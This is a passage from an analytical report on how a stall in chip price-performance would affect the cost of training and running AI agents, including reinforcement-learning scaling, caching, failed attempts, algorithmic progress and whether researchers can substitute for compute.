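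Salaries would slightly limit the increase in total cost, because a stall would not raise them. Cottier and colleagues closely examined four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, and found that pay for research staff, including equity, accounted for 29 to 49% of the total development cost. If hardware is 60% of a project's cost, making it 2.7 times as expensive only doubles the total. Salaries are probably a smaller share now, because compute budgets have grown so much since those models were developed.

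### How long a run can last

Longer training runs have provided about a third of the growth in developers' training compute. A longer run needs no extra chips, but it costs more because it uses the same chips for more time. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are probably not worthwhile, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods and might overtake a rival who started earlier. It also estimates that training runs for frontier language models will reach this length around 2027.

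A stall in chip progress would weaken the case for waiting to start a training run, as a simple model shows. Suppose a run must end on a fixed date and starts L years earlier. Its compute is proportional to L, but it uses the chips, methods and budget available at the start. If these improve at a combined rate g, starting early multiplies the run's effective compute by e^(−gL). The product, L × e^(−gL), is largest when L = 1/g. A best length of nine months means that g is 1.33, a combined improvement of 3.8-fold a year. If chips stop contributing their 1.4-fold, g falls to about 1.0 and the best length becomes a year. The longer run gives the developer a one-time gain of a third more compute from the same chips.

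A stall would also make a training run appear to cost less. Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip loses about 28% of its value in its first year because better chips arrive. In a stall, an owner who wrote the chip off evenly over eight years, as in the earlier example of longer chip lives, would charge only 12.5% of its price a year to training runs, so a run on new chips would look less than half as expensive. This wouldn't help a developer who can't raise the money to buy the chips.

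### Why longer tasks cost more to learn

The compute that an agent's rollouts take during reinforcement learning is roughly:

compute ≈ rollouts × tokens per rollout × 2 × active parameters

The factor of 2 counts the one multiplication and one addition the model performs per active parameter for each token. A million rollouts of 100,000 tokens each, on a model with 50 billion active parameters, take about 10^22 FLOP. If a dollar buys 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP, as in the earlier example of a rented H800, that costs about $22,000.

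The actual cost is higher than the formula gives. The model also has to learn from the rollouts, which takes about three times as much computation as generating them if the training procedure uses every token. Chips do less useful arithmetic per hour when they generate text because they spend more time waiting for data from memory. The formula also omits the extra computation needed to attend to earlier tokens in a long rollout.

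But the main problem is the length of the tasks. If they take ten times as many tokens, the same million rollouts take 10^23 FLOP, which approaches the total used to train AlphaGo Zero. Developers who want agents with longer time horizons have to train them on longer tasks, so the cost per attempt rises as the agents improve. Price-performance that grows 1.4-fold a year takes about seven years to offset a tenfold increase in length, but in a stall the developer pays for the whole increase.

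### What more reinforcement learning buys

Most of the public evidence on how much an agent gains from more attempts comes from mathematics problems. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) ran the largest open experiment, described in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia GB200s, which would cost more than $1.6 million at $4 an hour. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 problems and regularly tested it on 1,000 others, with 16 attempts at each. They first compared methods in fairly short runs, then combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL and used it in a single run of 100,000 chip-hours.

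The share of problems the model solved followed an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B at 2, roughly the value for ScaleRL, tripling the compute from M brings the model to 90% of its eventual gain, and tripling it again brings it to almost 99%. Any further compute can add only about 1% of the gain, whatever its price.

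Developers can raise the ceiling in other ways. One program generates the model's answers and another trains the model on them, and small rounding differences between the two had been disrupting the training. Doing the last step of the model's calculation in 32-bit numbers fixed this and raised the ceiling of an earlier version of the recipe from 52% to 61%. A larger model overtook the small one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 made it learn more slowly at first but raised its ceiling. The same may hold for agents, which need long rollouts, but Khatri and colleagues left agents to future work.

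The curve can save compute on experiments. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 hours of the long run and correctly predicted the next 50,000. Some methods looked better in small runs but had lower ceilings, and a developer can use the curve to spot this before paying for a large run. Spotting it early would be more valuable in a stall, because each failed run would cost more than if chips had kept getting cheaper.

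It is less clear that this works for agents. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the flat top of the curve usually appears only late in training, beyond what most developers can afford. Before that, a straight line fits about as well, meaning that each doubling of compute brings the same gain. Both curves reliably predicted results in mathematics for up to twice the compute they were fitted on, but predictions varied more for coding and planning, the skills agents depend on most.

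### Ord's argument and the reply

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that reinforcement learning has little room left to grow. His *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Both show scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model's score rose from about 20% to 80% when it used 100 times as much compute to answer, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training would take 10,000 times the compute. This roughly matches the training curve of o3, the next model, whose score rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

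Ord argues that developers could afford such poor returns only because they started with so little reinforcement learning. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is a good example. According to Khatri and colleagues, the reinforcement learning for its model R1-Zero took 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of the compute for pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. The table shows what would happen to the total if DeepSeek kept multiplying the reinforcement learning by ten and left the pre-training as it was:

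| Reinforcement learning (R1-Zero = 1) | Total training compute (pre-training = 1) | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | |
| 10 | 1.38 | × 1.3 |
| 100 | 4.75 | × 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 38.5 | × 8.1 |

The first tenfold increase raises the cost by a third, and the last multiplies it by eight. Ord thought in October 2025 that xAI had already reached the point where the two stages of training were equal, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to it. Cursor has probably passed that point, since 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5 went into its own additional training, though some of that may not have been reinforcement learning.

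Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that Ord's evidence is thin, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of its charts and Ord had to read the slopes from a few points. Better methods can also make the curve steeper. ScaleRL's curve is more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, an older method, though in much smaller runs than OpenAI's. OpenAI had little reason to make its reinforcement learning efficient when it was such a small part of the cost. Epoch AI adds that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks they couldn't do before, however long they thought.

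The reply makes Ord's figure of 10,000 look doubtful, but this training is still expensive. If new methods have doubled the slope, the same gain takes 100 times the compute. For a developer that already spends as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, that multiplies total training compute by about 50. Chips that improved 1.4-fold a year would take more than 11 years to offset that increase. Better methods therefore matter far more here than better chips, with or without a stall.

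### A better model from a smaller run

OpenAI has shown that a better agent doesn't always need a larger final training run. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. Each earlier full generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training to continue that pattern.

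Epoch AI thinks OpenAI got more for its money by giving a smaller model more training after pre-training, mainly in reasoning. It estimates very roughly that the new methods let a developer cut pre-training tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a model that took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training could be matched with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of later training. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but it would have needed more time, training tasks and experiments, and its competitors were catching up.

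The smaller run didn't make development cheaper. OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and much of that pays for the experiments that make such methods work. A stall would make those experiments more expensive too. Epoch AI also expected the saving to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, developers were increasing the training done on tasks after pre-training tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would soon take as much compute as pre-training. In a stall, a developer could copy OpenAI and train a smaller model for longer on tasks, but the saving would shrink as that training became most of the cost.

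## The cost of running an agent when chips stop getting cheaper

An agent uses far more compute on a task than a chatbot needs to answer a question. Epoch AI models an ordinary language model request as 8,000 input tokens and a long agent request as 128,000, each with 1,000 output tokens. At Cursor's standard prices for Composer 2.5, the ordinary request costs $0.0065 and the agent request $0.0665, about ten times as much. A chatbot can often answer with one request, while an agent's task can take 20 to 100 turns, according to Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a conference talk.

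### How the tokens add up

Because the model rereads the history of its task at every step, long tasks take a great deal of reading. If every step adds s tokens, the model reads s tokens at the first step, 2s at the second and n × s at the last. Over n steps, this comes to:

tokens read = s × n(n + 1) ÷ 2

At 2,000 tokens per step, an agent reads 110,000 tokens over a 10-step task and 10.1 million over a 100-step task. Ten times as many steps require 92 times as much reading.

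Composer 2.5's figures fit this pattern. An average benchmark task costs $0.44, of which writing accounts for at most about $0.04 at the standard price. The other $0.40 would pay for reading about 800,000 tokens at full price, which is what the formula gives for 33 steps of about 1,440 tokens each. The model would then read more than 50 tokens for every one it writes.

### What caching saves

Most of this reading is repetition, and providers can avoid much of the work. When a model processes a token, it computes some numbers that it uses again for later tokens. The chip can store these in a key-value (KV) cache and reuse them at the next step. With perfect caching, the model processes only 200,000 tokens in the 100-step task instead of 10.1 million.

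Stored tokens still cost money to use. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that a chip has to read the entire cache and the model's parameters from memory to write each new token. The next table uses Composer's standard price of $0.50 per million tokens and assumes, for illustration, that a provider charges a tenth of that for cached tokens. It leaves out the cost of writing new tokens.

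| Steps of 2,000 tokens | Tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | $0.001 | $0.001 |
| 10 | 110,000 | $0.055 | $0.015 |
| 100 | 10,100,000 | $5.05 | $0.60 |

Caching cuts the cost of the longest task by 88%. But the cost still grows much faster than the number of steps, because the agent rereads a longer history at each step, even at a discounted rate. Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the cost by 41 with caching and by 92 without it.

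Coding agents are well suited to caching. SemiAnalysis, which spent more than $3 million on a dataset of realistic agent traffic, describes this traffic as long conversations that reuse much of their earlier input. But while an agent waits for a test to finish, the chip may clear the agent's cache to make room for other users, then have to recompute it when the agent returns. WEKA's *NAND Research introduces scorecard measuring graphics processor inference work* (2026) describes chips that are fully busy but waste much of their time on such repeated work. WEKA sells storage systems that address this problem, so it has an interest in making the waste look large.

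An agent can also shorten its history. If it replaces everything so far with a 2,000-token summary after every ten steps, it reads about 1.3 million tokens over the 100-step task, an eighth of the original total, even without caching. But the summary may omit something the agent needs later.

Long histories also add to the cost because, in the standard design, a model compares each token it reads with every earlier one, so a history twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons. Epoch AI measured how long four models take to start answering as their input grows. The delay grows with the square of the input's length for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol, but almost in proportion to it for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Delay is only a rough guide to cost, but differences this large between models of the same generation suggest that developers can still reduce the cost of long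 histories without better chips.

### Paying for failed attempts

Agents often fail, and a user who wants a finished task also pays for the failures. Suppose an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and the user starts again after each failure. The expected cost E includes the first attempt and, with probability 1 − p, the cost of starting over:

E = c + (1 − p) × E, which gives E = c ÷ p

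If an attempt costs $0.60, a success costs $1.20 on average when half the attempts succeed, and $6 when one in ten does.

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. If it has a 90% chance of completing any ten steps, it completes 100 steps only 35% of the time. With caching, a success then costs about $1.71, over 100 times as much as a success on the 10-step task. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic because good agents correct some of their mistakes.

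The formula also assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success. An agent that always completes half of its tasks and never completes the other half has an average success rate of 50%, but retrying won't help with the tasks it can't do.

Someone or something also has to check whether each attempt succeeded. Automated tests can often do this for code, but other work may need a person. Suppose an attempt uses $0.60 of compute and succeeds half the time. If a person spends $10 worth of time checking each attempt, each success costs $21.20. If chip price-performance improved 1.4-fold a year for three years, the compute for each attempt would fall from $0.60 to $0.22, but the cost per success would fall by less than 4%. For tasks like this, a stall in price-performance would have little effect on cost, while a more reliable agent would save a lot.

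### How fast prices have fallen

The price of a given level of performance has fallen much faster than chips have improved. Running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024, according to Stanford's AI Index, cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. Chips that improved 1.4-fold a year would have lowered the price only to about $10. The remaining 150-fold reduction must have come mostly from better software, smaller models and competition. The rate of decline depends heavily on the level of performance, and Epoch AI has found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

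Prices per token can mislead because some models write much more than others to reach the same answer. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI therefore measured the cost of the whole answer in a 2026 report, *The Plunging Price of Thought*. They looked for the cheapest model that could reach each score at each date on five tests of mathematics, science and puzzle-solving. The cost fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report. In one example, a version of OpenAI's o3 answered difficult science questions at $0.30 each, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna achieved the same score at $0.0004 each. The cost of computing in general fell only 1.51-fold a year between 1940 and 2001.

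It is harder to say how much of this decline would continue if chips stopped improving. On average across the five tests, the cost of a given score fell by 66% a quarter when a model first reached it, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing it, that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until others catch up. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* points out that, if so, the cost of producing AI output may be falling more slowly than its price. The later rate is probably a better guide to lasting savings. It is equivalent to a 4.7-fold fall in cost each year, or about threefold after removing the 49% annual improvement in chips.

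Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) reached a similar figure in *The Price of Progress* using a different method. They collected current and past prices for running models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, and found that the price of achieving a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To isolate the effect of better methods, they looked only at open models, whose prices should depend less on any one company's market power, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining improvement was about threefold a year. The two estimates may agree partly by luck, since they rely on different tests and adjust for competition in different ways.

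Both probably overstate what a typical user saves. Developers may train models specifically for well-known tests, and few users switch to the cheapest suitable model whenever a new one appears. None of Emberson and Roodman's five tests is a long agent task, so their figures do not measure how quickly the cost of rereading a long history has fallen.

Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models on these tests was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and wrote more while reasoning.

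### Are longer tasks worth the money?

An agent's time horizon doesn't measure its cost. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* proposes dividing the cost of a task by the time a skilled person would need for it. An agent that does a two-hour task for $20, for example, costs $10 per hour of human work. If its time horizon and cost per task both triple each year, that hourly cost stays the same. If its cost grows faster than its time horizon, the agent becomes less competitive with people even as it takes on longer tasks.

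Ord finds moderate evidence that the hourly costs of frontier AI agents are rising exponentially. If so, some of the progress in time horizons comes from spending more on each task. A stall in hardware progress would then be especially harmful, because cheaper chips would no longer offset any of the increase in cost.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes this. It compared the cost of agents with the cost of people doing the same tasks, and found that the ratio at each new model's 50% time horizon had not increased. Among the tasks agents completed, longer ones were no more expensive relative to human labour than shorter ones. In its most informative test, Redwood capped the spending on each task at a fraction of the human cost. Even with a cap of 1/32, which allows an agent $50 for a task that would cost $1,600 in human labour, time horizons kept doubling about every three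 months.

Because this test caps spending, it is strong evidence against lavish spending as the explanation for the trend. It doesn't show that agents can do most work at 1/32 of the human cost. Half the attempts at a 50% time horizon fail, so a cap of 1/32 of the human cost per attempt allows up to 1/16 per success. The tasks also come from METR's collection, where results are easier to check than in much ordinary work.

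Redwood Research found that the ratio of agent cost to human cost has stayed level, but better chips helped keep it there. If chip price-performance stopped improving and everything else continued as before, the ratio for new frontier agents would rise about 1.4-fold a year. After five years, it would go from 1/16 to about a third. Agents would still be cheaper than people on these tasks, but by much less, and on tasks that need careful checking they might not be cheaper at all.

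Total spending depends on how much people use agents as well as on what each task costs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. That pace can't last long, but while it does, a year of chip progress at the usual rate offsets only about two weeks of growth in use.

### Savings that don't need better chips

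Software can make the same chip serve more users, mainly by reducing how much data the chip has to read from memory for each token. As an invented but not unusual example, suppose a chip holds 80 billion bytes, reads 3 trillion bytes a second, and runs a model of 30 billion parameters at one byte each. To write one token, the chip has to read the whole model, which takes a hundredth of a second, so a single user gets at most 100 tokens a second.

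Batching means serving several users at once, so that the chip reads the model once and writes a token for each of them. With 50 short chats whose caches total 5 billion bytes, the chip could write almost 4,300 tokens a second. Tom's Hardware notes that a provider gets the most out of its chips by batching many customers together, though each customer then waits longer.

Agents gain much less from batching because each has its own history, and the chip has to read every agent's cache separately. If each cache takes up 10 billion bytes, only five fit in memory beside the model. The chip then generates about 190 tokens a second across all five agents, so each token takes about 23 times as much chip time as a chatbot's. Memory therefore has a large effect on the cost of agents, and a price per token based on short chats can understate that cost.

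Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, helps agents more. If the provider halves the size of both the model and the caches, 13 agents fit on the same chip and together get about 490 tokens a second, 2.6 times as many as before. The provider can do this on an old chip, as long as the model stays accurate enough.

Providers can also use smaller models, which take less arithmetic and memory per token. The effect can be very large. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that, at the upper estimate, nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist, but only if they run on cheap models. Developers can also train models to reach an answer in fewer tokens. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), an informal summary of Epoch AI's work, gives Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as an example. An agent rereads its earlier tokens at each step, so using fewer tokens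 at an early step also reduces the work at every later step.

All of these savings would remain available in a stall, but some are close to their limit. A provider that already reads 98% of an agent's input from the cache, as in the 100-step example, has little left to gain from more caching. Threefold annual improvement from software could continue in a stall only if developers kept finding new savings, particularly ways to get the same performance from smaller models.

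### Chips that suit agents better

Better chips have recently helped agents more than the usual measures of price-performance suggest. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The capacity measure covers only hardware, so software explains none of this difference.

The calculation compares all the AI chips that companies had sold by the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold by the same quarter of 2026. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, describes how Epoch AI weighted the chips using its Inference Performance Index. The index estimates how many agent requests each chip can serve at the same time, when each request has 262,000 tokens of history in the model's cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process. The estimate depends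 on the chip's arithmetic speed, the size and speed of its memory, its connections to other chips and whether it can calculate with lower-precision numbers. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 4.2- to 5.1-fold growth in total capacity, which reflects uncertainty about how many chips of each kind were sold.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips account for most of the difference. By mid-2026, they provided about 73% of the capacity for running agents but only half of the peak arithmetic. On Epoch AI's index, one GB300, a later Blackwell chip, can do as much agent inference as eight H200s from the previous generation, though its advantage in 8-bit arithmetic is far smaller. With a long cache, a chip does little arithmetic but reads a lot of data, so more and faster memory helps more than additional arithmetic circuits.

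Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 shows that the average unit of arithmetic could support almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If arithmetic per dollar also improved by its recent 49%, a dollar spent on chips bought roughly 2.6 times as much capacity to run agents. This estimate is rough because it combines a measure of all the chips in use with a trend in the prices of new ones. Still, it suggests that agent users would have lost far more from a complete hardware stall that year than the trend in FLOP per dollar implies.

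Growth is already slowing, so this rate is a poor basis for projecting far ahead. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 had 3.3 times the agent capacity of those sold a year earlier, a smaller increase than that of the total stock. Epoch AI expects growth to slow further because the move to Blackwell was an unusually large step. The next step, from the GB300 to Nvidia's VR200, should raise capacity per chip about 2.2-fold.

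The index also measures what the hardware could do in principle. When Epoch AI checked it with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered only about half the calculated output. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, but if programmers could recover all of it, they would roughly double the output of chips companies already own.

These results complicate the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues, which attributes a threefold improvement to better methods. If their hardware prices mainly reflect arithmetic speed, some of that improvement may come from better memory and connections instead, and that part would stop if hardware progress stalled. The error is probably small for tests with short questions but could be considerable for agents with long histories.

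A stall in arithmetic per dollar need not stop hardware from getting better for agents. Chipmakers could pair the same arithmetic circuits with more memory, if they can get it. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that agents differ widely in how much memory they need for a given amount of arithmetic, and argues for data centres that combine different kinds of chips. A provider could use one kind to process new input, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and another to write the answers, which takes a lot of reading from memory. These gains would be limited, but they don't depend on smaller transistors.

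### What a stall would add to the bill

Suppose that software improvements cut the cost of a given level of performance to a third each year, and that chips would improve 1.4-fold a year without a stall. A task that costs $1 today would then cost about 1.35 cents after three years if chips kept improving and 3.7 cents if they stalled. The stall would make the task 2.7 times as expensive as it would have been, but it would still cost 1/27 of what it does today. If software improved only 1.5-fold a year, the task would cost about 11 cents with improving chips and 30 cents in a stall.

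The cost of running the newest agents would rise faster than it already does. Gundlach and colleagues' range of 3- to 18-fold a year includes the benefit of better chips. Without a 1.4-fold annual improvement in chips, the range would become roughly 4- to 25-fold if developers kept making models larger and letting them reason for longer at the same pace. Few customers would pay such increases for long. Developers would more likely slow the growth of their models, or reserve the most expensive ones for tasks where success is very valuable and failures are easy to detect.

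## Whether better software can replace better chips

Algorithmic progress acts as a multiplier on compute. If a new method reaches the same result with a third of the FLOP, it does as much for a developer's next model as tripling the number of chips would. Researchers multiply the two to get effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Software gains can add up to large savings in compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a model to predict text as well as GPT-2 took 1/700 as much compute in 2026 as in 2019. The compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

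Although software has improved faster than chips, it would have to improve faster still to make up for a stall in hardware, because its past gains are already part of the trend that the stall would interrupt. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.4-fold, effective compute on a fixed budget grows 4.2-fold a year. In a stall it would grow only threefold, so algorithms would have to improve 4.2-fold a year to make up the difference. Algorithmic progress might instead slow down if developers need ever more compute to find better methods or to benefit from them.

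### How fast algorithms improve

The usual estimate of threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. They analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months, a 22,000-fold gain over roughly a decade. The estimate covers only pre-training, not the later training that turns a language model into an agent.

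Estimates that include later training vary more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), another Epoch AI paper, combines many tests into one scale of capability and puts progress at about sixfold a year, with very wide bounds. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold. Ho's later estimate, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is tenfold, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

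The highest figures, 16- to 60-fold a year, come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing model falls. The calculation uses only the models that reached some level of capability with less training compute than any model before them.

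Catching up is easier than leading because, as Denain and Wu point out, a follower can read the leader's publications, train on the leader's outputs, or concentrate on something it now knows to be possible. The follower's total doesn't include the compute the leader spent finding all this out. The MIRI figure may therefore be a fair guide to how fast the compute needed for existing capabilities falls, but it is a poor guide to how fast software alone could advance the frontier.

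Some agreement between estimates is also weaker evidence than it appears. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, lists three sources with halving times of six to eight months. One is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another is the threefold yearly fall in the cost of inference, not the compute needed for training.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that much of this progress came from choosing better training data rather than from better algorithms. He suspects that Llama 2 (2023) still retains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008 than the newer Qwen3, but nobody tests for that. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI developers as far as he could tell. Developers could keep buying such data if hardware progress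 stalled. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pre-training data gives a one-time boost, but that developers may be able to keep producing material for later training, such as practice tasks for agents.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some improvements in software save a larger share of the compute in a large training run than in a small one. To find out how common this is, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reconstruct the 22,000-fold gain from its parts in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They took a small modern language model, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements, including the change of basic design described below, made the model only 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying their separate savings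 would have given 21.7. The researchers then added generous estimates from other research for better data and other changes they could not test. This brought the total to about 76-fold, leaving a factor of 290 unaccounted for.

Researchers also compared how two designs improve as they grow. The LSTM, the standard design before 2017, reads text in order and keeps a running memory of it. The Transformer, which replaced it, can look back at any earlier token directly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. If the gap kept widening at the same rate, switching to Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352 at the scale of typical training runs in 2023.

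A change in how developers split their compute between model size and training data had a similar effect. Until 2022, many followed a rule that made models too large and trained them on too little data. This wasted little compute in small runs but more in large ones, and Gundlach and colleagues calculate that correcting it had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 by 2023. The two changes account for 88% of the progress they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. That reconstructed progress totals 3,360-fold, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. For a developer with only 10^16 FLOP, the total might be 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over the same period.

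If this is right, growth in compute has produced part of what other studies count as algorithmic progress. Suppose developers only trained the same Transformer on more compute each year. Its advantage over an LSTM trained on the same compute would still grow by about 63% a year, even though the Transformer was no more efficient than the year before. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, a 63% gain means that the advantage rises roughly with the 0.35th power of compute. If a stall cut the growth in compute to 2.9-fold a year, this apparent progress would fall to about 45% a year.

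A straight line shows the difference between the two kinds of improvement:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

A method that raises b saves every developer the same share of compute, while one that raises k helps developers more the more compute they have. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes in its main estimate that all progress comes through b. Ho and colleagues allowed for changes in how efficiency scales when they fitted their data, and found those changes negligible. But newer models have usually been larger, so it is hard to tell from historical data whether a gain came from a better method or from its use at a larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues avoid this problem by running controlled experiments, but none of their models had more than 29 million parameters, and they had to extrapolate very far to reach the scale of 2023 models.

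Cunningham and colleagues interpret the same results more hopefully. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to have more compute every year. If they expected compute to stay scarce, they would have reason to look for methods that get more out of a run of fixed size, as university researchers already do. This seems plausible for a long stall, but nobody knows how much improvement they would find.

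### The compute that research needs

Developers find most of their methods by running experiments, even methods that work at every scale. It therefore matters that final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The rest is an upper limit on what OpenAI spent on experiments, since it also paid for other work. OpenAI's accounts don't show how much went to experiments alone. They listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI counted the research as $2 billion and combined it with the training figure because it could not tell how OpenAI separated them.

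Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion about whether followers, who can copy what works, need fewer experiments. MiniMax seems to support the idea that they do, since it spent a larger share of its research compute budget on final runs than OpenAI or Z.ai did. But without its Hailuo models, that share falls to about 12%, close to the figures for the other two.

A rough calculation shows what a stall could do to software progress. Cunningham and colleagues treat the growth of research effort as an average of the growth in each input, weighted by its share of spending:

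growth in research effort = labour's share × growth in labour + compute's share × growth in compute

This example uses logarithmic growth rates. Suppose that salaries make up a third of research costs and experiments two-thirds, that staff and experiment compute both grow threefold a year, and that algorithmic efficiency grows as fast as research effort. Algorithmic efficiency then grows threefold a year. If chips stop improving and spending grows as before, experiment compute grows only 2.1-fold a year, so research effort and algorithmic efficiency both grow 2.4-fold.

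On these assumptions, three years into a stall, the largest training run has 2.7 times less compute than it would have had without the stall, and the methods are about half as efficient, so effective compute is 5.4 times lower. This somewhat overstates the loss in the early years, because running fewer experiments doesn't immediately lead to fewer discoveries.

### Can researchers stand in for experiments?

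The calculation assumes a moderate degree of substitution between researchers and compute. The truth could be much better or much worse. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe research with a function that economists often use for such questions:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, K is experiment compute, L is labour (human or AI), and γ sets the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and adding labour can raise research effort without limit on a fixed amount of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, like cooks and ovens, and the scarce input limits how far research effort can rise. If σ is 1, the function becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

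The table gives an example in which both inputs have equal weight. Without a stall, compute, labour and research effort would all equal 1. Three years into a stall, compute is 0.36.

| Elasticity σ | Research effort, same labour | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.9 | 19 |
| 2 (substitutes) | 0.64 | 3.5 | 260 |

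Doubling the labour is enough to make up for the missing compute if the elasticity is 2, but no amount of labour is enough if it is 0.5.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, developers should have responded by using much more compute per employee. They did, and the baseline estimate of σ is 2.58. This means that when wages rose 10% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose by about 28%.

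But a researcher may need experiments of a certain size, and not just a certain number of FLOP. A test on a tiny model may reveal little about a frontier model, and frontier models keep growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried another version, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a developer can run:

experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

Here x describes how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If a run at a thousandth of the full size is informative enough, x is 1,000. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all. The results differ because a FLOP became cheaper relative to wages, while an experiment at the size of the latest models became more expensive.

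Neither estimate is very reliable. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and some of the wage data come from job postings. The baseline result also drops to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. They describe this as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 would make compute and labor complements rather than substitutes.

The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for most companies and years, so they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. This fits poorly with Epoch AI's finding that final training runs take a small minority of research spending. It also means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data, although they want to measure the effect of changing it. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.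 Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### The case for a software-driven acceleration

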